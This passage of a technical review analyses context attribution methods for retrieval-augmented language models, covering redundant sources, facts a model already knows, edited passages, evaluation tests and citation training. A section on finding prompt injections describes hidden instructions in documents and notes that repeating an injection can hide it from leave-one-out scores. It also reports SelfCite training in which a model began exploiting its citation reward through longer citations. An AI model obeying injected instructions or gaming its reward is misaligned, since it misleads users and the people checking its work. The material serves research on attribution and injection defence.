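Sengupta and colleagues explain the aim with a traveller looking for a café. Two people say to turn left, a third says to take the second right, and the traveller turns left. The first adviser should get the credit and the second almost none, because the second only repeated the advice. But the formula gives both zero, because each adviser's information is fully recoverable from the other's, as Sengupta and colleagues prove for exact duplicates. Their claim that adding a redundant source leaves the other sources' scores unchanged can't be right, since adding a copy of the one passage that mattered lowers that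 passage's score to zero.

Leave-one-out scores behave in the same way. In one of the paper's experiments, which used GPT-2, a small and old model, on 30 examples with overlapping passages, the reported averages and standard deviations for RISE and leave-one-out are identical to the last digit. Another experiment measured how much each method splits credit among copies, where lower is better. Attention weights scored best at 0.29, followed by RISE at 0.50 and ordinary removal at 0.73. Elsewhere the paper reports 0.06 to 0.10 for RISE on the same measure, which is hard to reconcile with 0.50.

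Mutual information is also hard to use for explaining a single answer, because it is an average over many prompts in which the sources vary. With one question and one fixed set of passages, nothing varies, so the experimenter has to use other prompts or an approximation such as leave-one-out.

Even if these problems were solved, RISE would only show whether a source is irreplaceable. That is useful to know before relying on a single document that might disappear or turn out to be wrong, but most users want to know where the answer came from. An attacker could also hide a malicious instruction from RISE by planting it twice, because both copies would score zero. Leave-one-out already failed in this way on the stories with five planted copies. This weakens Sengupta and colleagues' argument that ignoring repetition makes explanations safer because an attacker could otherwise make a malicious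 instruction look important by repeating it.

A more useful version in the paper's appendix scores a group of sources together. The duplicates would together get the whole effect, as they do when an experimenter removes both passages. A formula then divides this effect among the members in a chosen order, so the first copy gets all of it and the second gets none. That is the right result for the café example, but it depends entirely on which copy one counts first.

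Sengupta and colleagues also suggest using the idea to shorten prompts. Their program always keeps the most recent part of the context, scores each older source by what it adds to that part, and keeps those with the highest scores. Two older copies of an important passage would both score high, so the program could keep both. Cutting every source with a leave-one-out score of zero would remove both copies. Deleting one such source at a time and recomputing the scores after each deletion is safer, because once one copy is gone, the other's score rises to 0.8 and it stays in the prompt. For ten passages, this takes at most 56 runs.

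## Answers the model already knows

When a model already knows the answer, a passage that supports it can score zero, as an irrelevant one would. This happened to the passage about Paris in the already-known case. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) give a more practical example. A retrieved passage correctly states that a command works in version 1 of the software library pandas, but gets a low score because the model already knew this. A system that drops low-scoring passages would discard the evidence a programmer needs to check the answer.

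Knowledge in the weights can also partly hide a passage's effect. Suppose the probability of "sunny" is 0.9 with a passage and 0.1 without it, so the leave-one-out score is 0.8. If further training raises the probability without the passage to 0.6, the score falls to 0.3, although the passage, question and answer are the same. The passage now makes the answer only 1.5 times as likely, so it would fail Cohen-Wang and colleagues' factor-of-two test of relevance.

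### The same passages before and after training

Trinh and colleagues measured this effect by teaching models new material and comparing scores before and after. They used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and two collections of text. For each question, they retrieved three relevant passages from each collection, shuffled the six, and had GPT-4o join them into one continuous document. They then fine-tuned three open models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B) on one of the collections, so that three of the six passages repeated text from the fine-tuning and the other three were new.

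Fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy on questions asked without any context from 42.2% to 76.6%, and the smaller Qwen model's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. The first three score passages by the probability of the answer, and their scores shifted downwards after fine-tuning. TokenShapley compares the model's internal states for the answer with those for the context, and its scores changed only slightly. One would expect this pattern if knowledge in the weights masks the effect of removing passages.

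To find out whether the order of the passages also changed, they compared the rankings before and after with rank-biased overlap:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-\rho)\sum_{d \ge 1} \rho^{\,d-1} A_d$$

Here A_d is the share of the top d passages that the two rankings have in common. With ρ set to 0.5, agreement on the top passage counts for half the total, agreement on the top two for a quarter, and so on. Identical rankings score 1.

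| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

This measure drops sharply with small changes at the top of a ranking. Swapping only the top two passages lowers it to 0.5. Two random rankings of six passages would average about 0.32, so the lowest of these results are hardly better than chance.

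The methods may still have worked. When a model gets 96.8% of the questions right without context, passages can add little, so most of the scores should be close to zero and their order mostly noise. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the rankings depend on the model's knowledge as well as on the context, which seems right. But fine-tuning changes more than a model's knowledge. They did not include a model fine-tuned for equally long on unrelated text, which would have shown how much of the reordering comes from fine-tuning itself.

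### Telling known passages from new ones

In a second test, Trinh and colleagues examined whether the scores could be used to identify passages the model had seen in fine-tuning. They kept only the questions that the fine-tuned model, but not the original, answered correctly without context. None of the methods labels passages as known or new, so they added a rule to convert scores into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counts as new if it has at least an equal share of the total positive score, which is one sixth for six passages. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the cut-off depends on how well the model can produce the answer without context. If it can do so with certainty, a passage counts as new when its score is at least half the highest score.

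Half the passages were new, so guessing would get 50% of the labels right. The best result was 52%, for TokenShapley with Llama.

This result was almost inevitable for the methods that measure changes in the answer. The test was designed so that the fine-tuned model could answer every question without any passages, so it needed the new passages no more than the known ones. A removal score depends on whether the model knows the answer, not on whether it has seen the passage before.

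A fairer test would use questions that need one known fact and one new one. For example, a model might learn in fine-tuning that Savrak is the capital of Suvsambil, but not what the weather is like in Savrak. If asked about the weather in Suvsambil's capital, it could still answer without the passage about the capital, but not without the passage about the weather. The leave-one-out scores would be about 0 for the capital passage and 0.8 for the weather passage, correctly distinguishing known information from new.

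Trinh and colleagues chose fine-tuning because the training data of most open models isn't public. Fine-tuning is a reasonable substitute for ordinary training, but they trained a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA) for three passes over one collection, whereas a model's original training may include a well-known fact in thousands of different wordings. They suggest repeating the experiment with other kinds of fine-tuning. The "new" passages may also have been in the models' original training data.

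It is also unclear what the models learned. In one place, the paper describes the test questions and answers as drawn from the fine-tuning data. If so, the models may have memorised the answers themselves, which would explain the jump to 96.8% and make all six passages unnecessary.

### Should a supporting passage keep its score?

Trinh and colleagues regard the lower scores as a failure. They distinguish between what a passage's text contributes and what the knowledge in it contributes. In their view, a passage that supports the correct answer should score high even if the model has also learned the fact, because that knowledge still leads to the answer.

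By contrast, Cohen-Wang and colleagues write that if a model makes a statement from what it learned in training, an attribution method should not attribute that statement to any part of the context. On this contributive reading, a score near zero for the passage about Paris is correct, because the passage did not affect the answer.

The contributive definition fits the method better, since removing a passage measures only its influence on the answer. Trinh and colleagues say they adopt this definition too, but they judge a passage's importance by whether it helps the model reach the correct answer, even when the model would reach it anyway. This is close to corroborative attribution. They are right, however, that a user who sees only a low score may wrongly conclude that the passage is irrelevant.

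The contributive reading is also incomplete, because a score of zero shows that the model didn't need the passage, but the model may still have taken the answer from it. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, found signs that models often take answers from the passage even when they could have recalled them. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal states whether an answer came from the context or from memory. Each training example had only one possible source for the answer, because they deleted a name from the passage if the model could recall it unaided and left it in if it couldn't.

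They then applied the classifier to questions that the model could answer from either source, and it assigned 87.1% of the answers to the context. With irrelevant passages, it assigned 92% of the answers to memory, so it wasn't merely detecting that a passage was present. But it did worse when an unrelated passage contained the words of the answer, so matching words may account for some of the 87.1%. The figure is suggestive at best, because nobody knows the true source of these answers and the models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters.

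The table shows how to treat such a passage for different purposes.

| Purpose | What matters | A passage that repeats a known fact |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a statement | Whether the passage supports it | Keep it, whatever its removal score |
| Correcting a false answer | Whether removing the passage changes the answer | A zero correctly warns that removal won't help |
| Shortening the prompt | Whether the same model still answers correctly | It can go, but the reader loses the evidence |
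| Judging whether the search was worthwhile | How much the whole context changed the answer | A zero is correct |
| Training a model to cite | Whether the citation supports the statement, and perhaps whether the model used it | A zero shouldn't count against the citation |

The case in the last row is a practical concern for Trinh and colleagues. SelfCite trains models to cite, and part of its reward depends on how much removing the cited text lowers the answer's probability. A correct citation for a well-known fact would receive little of that part of the reward.

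### Running the model without context

The simplest control is to run the model on the question without any retrieved text. If v is about as high for the empty context as for the full one, low scores for single passages don't indicate whether those passages are relevant. This run also distinguishes answers the model already knows from cases where passages score low because they duplicate each other.

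Jain and Vedam ran this control on 200 HotpotQA questions with Qwen-3 8B. The share of correct answers fell from 0.580 with retrieved passages to 0.220 without them, and average F1 fell from 0.629 to 0.270. At least 62% of the correct answers therefore depended on the passages. The model could have given the rest without them, and for those answers, removing a passage might show no effect. An experimenter can't tell from the averages which answers these are, so explaining a single answer requires running the control on that question.

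Stronger models can presumably answer more questions without the retrieved text. When Jain and Vedam deleted one important passage in their removal test, Qwen lost about half of its correct answers, while GPT-5.2 lost only 30%. GPT-5.2 may have answered more questions from memory, although Jain and Vedam didn't run it without context.

The result also depends on the instructions. Jain and Vedam normally told the model to use only the supplied context, but in the control they told it to answer from its own knowledge. Fasolino found that Llama 3.1 8B was about six points more accurate when it had no context and was free to use what it knew than when it was given retrieved passages and told to use nothing else. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without context and "Not enough information" with it.

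Under such a strict instruction, masking can disappear. If the model declines to answer whenever the supporting passage is missing, the passage gets a high score even when the model could answer without it. The score is correct because the answer in that system does depend on the passage. Running the question without context twice is therefore useful, once with the original instructions to show what the answer depends on, and once with instructions that allow answers from training to show what the model can answer without retrieved text.

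*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, credits retrieval with a correct answer only if the model fails without the evidence and the evidence changed its answer. This is a sensible standard for measuring the benefit of retrieval, but it is too strict as a test of what the model read, because it excludes every answer that the model took from a passage but could also have remembered.

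### Using facts the model can't know

Another control is to use facts that the model can't have learned, as Nematov and colleagues did with Suvsambil. Any correct answer must then come from the context or from a guess. Recent news works similarly. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked six models about events after their training data ended. Without context, the models got only 1.3% to 10.0% of the questions right.

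However, invented facts also make a task harder in other ways. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) measured this with matched pairs. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, wrote 12 questions for each, and made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing the names, numbers and dates without changing the structure of the text or the reasoning each question required.

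All nine models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on the fictitious versions when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. On one type of question, accuracy fell by up to 15.7 percentage points. But when the models answered incorrectly on the fictitious versions, they rarely gave the real-world answer. Familiar material therefore seems to help models reason about a text, as well as recall the answer.

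Invented facts are therefore better for testing an attribution method than for explaining a particular answer. They show whether the method finds the right passage when the model can't answer from memory, but a model may read a passage about Suvsambil differently from one about France.

### Editing the fact in the passage

The most direct way to test whether an answer comes from the passage or from the model's memory is to make the two disagree. As with the antonym edits described earlier, an experimenter edits the passage, changing "Paris is the capital of France" to "Lyon is the capital of France", and checks whether the model's answer changes to Lyon.

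For hundreds of questions, Abbas and colleagues picked a value, typically a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, and replaced it everywhere in the context with a false one. They discarded a case if the new answer contained neither value. At first they left the passages' titles unedited, which roughly doubled the share of answers that seemed to come from memory. A single missed copy can therefore distort this test too.

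With the titles corrected, the models still gave the original value in 1.2% to 15.7% of cases. Among five Qwen2.5 models, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. Abbas and colleagues counted 364 of the largest model's answers as following the passage, but 140 of these gave the true value alongside the false one, with an objection that the source seemed wrong.

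More recent models also follow edited text most of the time, unless instructed otherwise. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence in front of each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The models answered only 46% to 62% of the questions correctly without context, so these rates include many questions they couldn't already answer. But when the prompt also included the models' earlier answers, GPT-5.5 still adopted the false answer for 98.2% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and Claude did so for 93.2%.

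The models followed the false sentence less often when their earlier answer appeared as their own turn in the conversation. In that setup, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed it about 85% of the time overall and about 71% of the time for the best-known third of the subjects. The instruction had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, all five models in the study followed the false sentence every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time, Claude 8% and DeepSeek V3 71%.

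Lai and Huang used whole false passages about news events. In one prompt, they allowed the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and told it to give the answer it believed. In another, they told the model to check the passage but treat it as the main source. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false answer.

| Model | Older events, both sources | Older events, passage first | Events after training, both sources |
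|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.0 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 93.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 94.1 |

With the same prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted far fewer false answers about older events, many of which it had learned about in training, than about events after its training. Switching to the passage-first prompt changed 552 of its correct answers to false ones. A third prompt, which warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge, restored 546 of them. So the model still had the knowledge, but whether it used it depended on the prompt.

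### Why following an edit doesn't settle the source

If the model changes its answer to "Lyon", the edited passage caused the new answer, but this doesn't show that the original passage caused "Paris". The edit creates a conflict that didn't exist in the original run. A model might answer from memory when the passage agrees, and use the passage only when the two differ. Brink and colleagues make this objection to studies that infer the source of an answer from such conflicts, because the result also depends on how the model resolves them.

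An answer that doesn't follow the edit is equally hard to interpret, because the model may have answered from memory only when the edit seemed implausible. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5 7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases. This share rose to 8.2% for 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. The source of the original answer can't depend on which false date an experimenter picks afterwards, so at least some of these cases must reflect the model's reaction to the edit.

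It helps to combine the edit with a run without context.

| Answer without context | Answer after the edit | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Follows the edit | The original answer came from the passage |
| Same | Follows the edit | The passage can override memory, but either could have produced the original answer |
| Same | Stays the same | Memory is enough, and the model didn't accept the edit |
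| Different | Stays the same | Another passage or an unedited copy supplies the answer |

The case in the second row is probably common for well-known facts, because recent models readily follow a false passage. Removing the passage then leaves the answer unchanged, while editing it changes the answer. Both results are correct, since the passage wasn't necessary for the original answer but could still have changed it.

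Measurements of probability don't resolve this ambiguity either. Abbas and colleagues used their edited cases to compare ten methods for distinguishing answers recalled from memory from answers taken from the context. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667, depending on the model. The best method, which compared the model's probabilities at the disputed word with and without context, averaged 0.79, but they point out that it measures what the model had in memory, not what it used to answer.

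## Testing the explanations and using them

If a removal method gives a source a high score, removing that source should make the original answer much less likely, and anyone with the model can check this. Most tests of attribution methods therefore consist of further removals. These tests need no human labels, but they favour methods that work the same way.

### Removing the top sources and predicting random removals

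Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two tests that have become standard. In one, the experimenter removes the k highest-scoring sources together and measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls:

$$\text{Drop}_k = v(D) - v(D \setminus T_k)$$

Here v is the log-probability, D is the full set of sources, and T_k contains the k highest-scoring sources, where k is usually 1, 3 or 5. If removing one method's top sources lowers v more than removing another's, the first method has found sources that mattered more to the answer.

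The other test, the linear datamodeling score, uses every source's score. The experimenter removes random sets of sources and records the probability of the original answer each time. The prediction for each context is the sum of the remaining sources' scores. The result is Spearman's rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities, which is 1 if the predictions put the contexts in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than chance. Since only the order counts, a method can score 1 even if it gets the size of every effect wrong.

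The table shows the results of both tests on the four small cases. The scores are the Shapley values from earlier, and the correlation uses all four possible contexts.

| Case | Scores of A and B | Drop, k = 1 | Drop, k = 2 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole source | 0.8 and 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1 |
| Duplicates | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0 | 2.20 | 0.82 |
| Two-step question | 0.4 and 0.4 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.82 |
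| Already known | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

For the duplicates, no method can produce a drop with k = 1, because removing either passage alone changes nothing. A low drop can therefore result from repetition in the context rather than a poor choice of passage. The rank correlation is the same for the duplicates as for the two-step question, so it doesn't show whether a method can distinguish redundancy from joint dependence.

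In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' own experiments, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention weights, gradients and text similarity. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of several benchmarks. One was TyDi QA, where each question comes with a whole Wikipedia article, averaging 166 sentences.

### How the test can decide the winner

No method can beat exact leave-one-out on the first test when k is 1, because its score is the drop that the test measures. ContextCite has a similar advantage in the second test because it fits a formula to random removals, and the test checks its predictions for other random removals. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* makes this objection to both tests.

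The results still have some value despite the overlap. The contexts in the second test are new, so a method can't do well by memorising its own runs, and contributive attribution is supposed to predict the effects of removing text. But the tests miss the same things the methods miss. For example, if the model can give a fact without the passage that states it, that passage gets a low score and the test confirms the score.

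Trinh, Zhu and Szyller therefore also judged the top sources by whether the model answered correctly. They compared four conditions: no context, the full context, only the top k sources, and everything except the top k. If a is the share of questions answered correctly in each condition and T is the set of top sources, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{a(T) - a(\varnothing)}{a(D) - a(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{a(D) - a(D \setminus T)}{a(D) - a(\varnothing)}$$

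Sufficiency is the share of the context's benefit that the top sources provide alone, and necessity is the share lost without them. The combined score is the square root of their product, so a method must do well on both to score highly.

The next table compares the three tests. The drop and the correlation are for Llama 3 8B on TyDi QA. The combined score is an average over three models and three values of k, measured on the cybersecurity questions that Trinh and colleagues also used for their fine-tuning experiment.

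| Method | Drop, k = 1 | Rank correlation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 64.2 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| AttriBoT | 38.9 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| TracLLM | 17.3 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| TokenShapley | 11.2 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

TracLLM comes third on the standard tests and first on the combined score, where it led in seven of the nine combinations of model and k. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since Trinh and colleagues didn't run all the tests on the same data. More of it probably comes from TracLLM's search, which discards most of the context early to find a handful of important passages and so gives little information about how 166 sentences rank against one another.

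The combined score isn't neutral either, because one of the three quantities TracLLM uses to score a passage is the probability of the answer given that passage alone, which is close to what the sufficiency test measures. The numbers may also be rough. With Llama, every sufficiency and necessity figure for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM is a multiple of one eighth to within rounding, which suggests very few questions separated the conditions or the researchers rounded the accuracies before dividing. With Llama alone, TracLLM's lead over ContextCite is also smaller, at 0.52 to 0.44.

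AttriBoT's figure in the table also looks odd. The method approximates leave-one-out, which nothing can beat at k = 1, yet ContextCite's top source caused a much larger drop. AttriBoT came first on this test with both Qwen models, so its shortcuts may have worked badly with Llama. If so, exact leave-one-out would do better than the table suggests.

The combined score is also a poor measure in the small cases. For the duplicates with k = 1, it is 0 even though no better choice exists, because the chosen passage is sufficient but not necessary. For the two-step question, it is 0 because the chosen passage is necessary but not sufficient. Researchers should report sufficiency and necessity separately, because the separate scores distinguish these cases and the rank correlation can't.

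### Planting the evidence

Experimenters who decide which documents contain the answer can check the scores against that choice, as well as against more removals. In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built contexts with exactly two documents that each stated a different correct answer to the question, and filled the remaining places with documents that stated none. They then measured how often a method ranked a planted document above a filler one, where guessing would score 0.5.

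The result depended almost entirely on the filler. When it came from searches on unrelated topics and the context held 24 documents, BM25, a standard keyword score, and embedding similarity both scored nearly 1, while leave-one-out scored 0.829. BM25 and embedding similarity measure how well a document matches the question. Liu, Wang and colleagues then used filler on the same topic as the question. In contexts of three documents, BM25 scored 0.444 and embedding similarity 0.484, while leave-one-out scored 0.876. With 24 documents, leave-one-out still scored 0.824.

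The second version is the realistic one, because a search engine returns documents on the topic of the question. A test with off-topic filler mostly measures whether a method can recognise the topic. Still, the two matching measures are weak baselines, because they compare each document only with the question, not the answer. RAGonite's evaluation included a stronger baseline, which compared sources with the answer and nearly equalled removal.

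Leave-one-out may be right about the model even when the test counts an error. If the model already knew one of the answers, or ignored one of the planted documents, a correct contributive score would be low. Using invented facts, like those about Suvsambil, would rule out the first possibility.

In a further test, some of the filler repeated the planted answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured what share of the answers the top-ranked documents covered, over 1,200 conditions. Leave-one-out covered 79.2%, which is 14.4 percentage points more than a random ranking. ContextCite beat the random ranking by 10.5 points, and BM25 did no better than chance. Other evidence indicates that leave-one-out fails when sources repeat one another, but this measure does little to penalize that failure. Finding any one document for each answer earns full credit, and documents that state the same answer in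 different words can each keep a small leave-one-out score.

They also replaced each document with neutral text of the same length instead of deleting it. Replacement gained 13.4 points over a random ranking, and deletion gained 14.4, so the shift in the other documents' positions caused by deletion probably had little effect on the result.

### Asking people

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen with automated removal tests and with human ratings. The human ratings supported the automated results, which had favoured MExGen. But people also rated some ways of comparing answers, and some scoring methods, as more faithful than others that had seemed equally good in the automated tests.

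These ratings help in choosing an explanation that users will accept. They are much weaker evidence of what caused the answer, because people can only judge whether the highlighted text looks like a reasonable basis for it, as in the user studies of RAG-Ex's successor.

### Checking answers and pruning the context

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried three uses for ContextCite in 2024, all with small models. One was to help a model check its own answers. They had Llama 3 8B answer 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and used 256 runs per answer to find the top sources. They then had the model combine each question and its answer into one statement and judge, from the top sources alone, whether the statement was justified. The probability the model assigned to "yes" separated correct answers from wrong ones substantially better than when it was given the whole context.

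The check treats an answer as suspect if the text that caused it doesn't support it. This should work well when the model misreads a passage. It can't catch a false passage that the model read correctly, because that passage supports the false answer it caused. It may also reject correct answers that the model learned in training, because the top-ranked sentences might then have nothing to do with the answer.

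The second use was to shorten the context. The model answered from the full context, ContextCite picked the top sources, and the model answered again from those alone. This raised average F1 on HotpotQA with the top 2 to 16 sources, and on Natural Questions, where the contexts are longer, with the top 8 to 128.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in the first answer. If the model relied on the wrong sentences, the error remains, because pruning keeps the sources behind that answer. If the model found the right sentences but misread them because of distracting text nearby, pruning removes the distraction. The improvement suggests that at least some errors were of the second kind. However, 256 extra runs per question is a lot of computation for a better answer, and newer models may be less easily distracted.

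Liu, Wang and colleagues tested a related use in 2026, for questions with several correct answers. A model writes five responses, reading five documents before each. After each response, the program uses leave-one-out scores to identify which documents the model used, then favours documents on other aspects of the question. Combined with a change to how the model picks its words, this method found 30.9% of the known answers, compared with 23.7% when the model reread the same five documents every time.

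But simply moving down the search results, five new documents at a time, found 30.3%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Without the change to word choice, the program found 30.0%. Using the scores, the program read about 11 different documents, while the simple method read 25. However, computing the scores takes six extra passes through the model per response, so it's unclear whether they save work overall.

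### Finding injected instructions

The third use was to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document for the model to follow. If an injection works, it causes the answer, so it should have a high score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite ranked the injected text first in over 95% of cases, a figure that combines three very different tests.

| Model and attack | Successful attacks tested | Ranked first | In the top three |
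|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, written by hand | About 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, optimised by computer | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B, optimised by computer | 91 | 98.9% | 100% |

The Llama attack dominates because it accounts for about two thirds of the cases. The other two samples are so small that a single case changes the result by about five percentage points. The computer-optimised attack on Phi-3-mini succeeded on only about 2% of the 1,000 articles tried.

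In one of the failures, an article about a Japanese pool player contained a hidden instruction to mention 10-ball, a variety of pool. The model mentioned it in an otherwise ordinary answer. Most of the answer still came from the rest of the article, so the injection didn't rank first. Scoring only the statement about 10-ball would probably have found the injection.

In another case, the attack was meant to make the model refuse to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York. ContextCite ranked a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire above the injected text. This counted as a failure, but the model refused even without the injection, so the attribution was very likely right.

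All these tests began with an attack that had worked. Even an answer drawn from harmless documents has a highest-scoring source, so a high rank doesn't show that an attack took place. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose the method as a way to choose a few sources for a person to inspect, and the results are good for that purpose. An attacker can make the search harder by repeating the instruction, as the TracLLM experiments with five copies showed.

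### Asking a model which document mattered

Asking a model what it relied on takes much less computation than removing documents, but the two methods usually disagreed in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026). The study used controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, each with about nine web documents that argued for one side or the other. On 200 of the questions, Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B to name the document whose removal would have the most impact, then removed each document in turn and recorded which removal changed the probability of "yes" the most. The model had named that document on only 26% of the questions.

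Picking a document at random would be right about 11% of the time, so the reports contain some information, but they are too unreliable to replace removal. The 26% figure may understate their accuracy, because it was measured against leave-one-out, which handles documents like these badly. With four or five documents on each side, several probably contained the same argument. A model that named one of three equally important documents would be marked wrong two times out of three.

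Other results in the paper suggest that many of the differences were tiny. Giving Llama all the documents moved its average probability of "yes" from 0.681 to 0.688. The reported average size of the shift, regardless of direction, was also under one percentage point, so the small change in the average wasn't the result of large shifts cancelling out. If nine documents together have so little effect, the document with the largest individual effect may differ negligibly from the others. Still, adding the documents flipped Llama's answer on 12.1% of the questions.

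Repetition also had an effect. In a separate experiment, Naphade gave the model up to ten documents that all opposed its initial answer. Llama changed its answer in 62.9% of cases when the documents differed, and in 69.8% when they were paraphrases of a single document. Leave-one-out can easily miss such combined effects.

A fairer test would use only questions where removing one document had a clearly larger effect than removing any other. Alternatively, it could score the effect of removing the named document as a share of the largest effect from removing any one document. Naming the second most influential document would then earn partial credit, and a near-tie wouldn't count as a failure.

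### Citations that the model may not have used

A citation beside a sentence is another kind of report, and most readers probably take it to mean that the sentence came from the cited document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguished correct citations from faithful ones and treated a causal relationship between the cited text and the answer as a basic condition of faithfulness. Abbas and colleagues later applied this distinction.

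The claim that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful comes from the same paper. That figure is a maximum, not a typical rate, so it is weak evidence that most citations in RAG systems are unfaithful. The percentage also depends on how influence is tested. For example, a plain removal test would count a citation as unfaithful whenever the model already knew the fact or another passage repeated it.

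### SelfCite: training a model to cite what it needs

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used removal to train citations instead of checking them afterwards. For each statement in an answer, the model proposes several sets of sentences to cite. Two measurements determine the reward for a set E, where D is the full context and v is the log-probability of the statement:

- the drop, v(D) − v(D \ E), which is large if the statement needs the cited sentences;
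- the hold, v(E) − v(D), which is high if the cited sentences are enough without the rest.

When the two are added, v(D) cancels out:

$$\text{reward}(E) = v(E) - v(D \setminus E)$$

The reward therefore compares a context containing only the cited sentences with one containing all the other sentences. The table gives the reward for each possible citation in the small cases.

| Case | Cite A | Cite B | Cite both |
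|---|---|---|---|
| Sole source | 2.20 | −2.20 | 2.20 |
| Duplicates | 0 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Two-step question | 0 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Already known | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scoring whole sets in this way handles two cases that scores for single sources get wrong. It favours citing sources for both steps of the two-step question, and it finds both duplicates, though a reader might prefer only one. It doesn't help with facts the model already knows, because every citation then gets the same reward, including one to the irrelevant passage about the border with Spain. Trinh and colleagues' concern about training on this signal therefore applies to the whole reward.

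The first row shows another weakness. Citing the useless passage B along with A doesn't lower the reward, so a model can get the full reward by citing everything. Chuang and colleagues ran into this problem. They excluded sets of more than 384 tokens unless the set was a single sentence. In training, they also added random nearby sentences to the worse of each pair of citations, so that length alone wouldn't distinguish good citations from bad. Without this step, the average citation grew from 106 to 153 tokens and citation F1 on HotpotQA fell from 71.5 to 60.5. Citation F1 combines how fully the cited text supports each statement with how much of the cited text is relevant.

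To test the reward without training, they generated ten citations per statement with an 8-billion-parameter model and used different rules to pick the best one. The F1 scores below are for HotpotQA, and the lengths are averages over five datasets.

| How the citation was chosen | Citation F1 | Average length, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The model's first choice | 64.1 | 84 |
| Longest | 65.1 | 140 |
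| Largest drop | 66.6 | 93 |
| Highest hold | 67.0 | 93 |
| Drop and hold together | 68.8 | 93 |

Across the five datasets, choosing citations by the full reward raised average F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer the chosen citations gave 77.9 without the extra proposals, and combining training with selection gave 79.1. Training took only 2,000 examples and hardly affected the correctness of the answers. With 8,000 examples, citations grew to 195 tokens and F1 on HotpotQA fell almost to its starting value, so the model had probably begun to exploit the reward again.

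ContextCite scored 68.9 on the same five datasets with 256 runs per answer and 64.3 with 32. These scores don't show that SelfCite is better at finding causes, because GPT-4o graded the citations on corroboration, meaning whether the cited text supported each statement. ContextCite also explained answers from a different version of the model, which had no special training in citation. The experiment does show that a reward based on causes can improve how well citations support statements. When a model has to read the context to answer, as in these tests on long documents, the text that causes a statement is usually the text that supports it.

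### Looking inside a model as it cites

SelfCite changes which sentences a model cites, but it doesn't show how the model produces citations. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied this in Llama 3.1 8B with activation patching, which tests a model's internal values much as removal tests retrieved text. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same form, and instructed the model to add "[1]" only if the document supported the answer. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the model's likelihood of opening a citation bracket instead of ending the sentence.

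Many parts of the model contributed to the decision to cite. Disrupting one attention head removed over 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single head could restore most of it. Much of the signal came from a name appearing in both the document and the question. If the document says "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question asks for the capital of Uganda, an early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the result carries over to the same word in the question. Patching the values at that word in the question was enough to switch the citation on or off, although the question's text was identical in both runs.

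The values at the answer itself were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss take this as a sign that one process may determine whether the model cites a document while another, running alongside it, produces the answer. If so, a model could take a fact from memory and still cite a document because it mentions the right name. This would explain how citations can be correct without being faithful. But they didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap.

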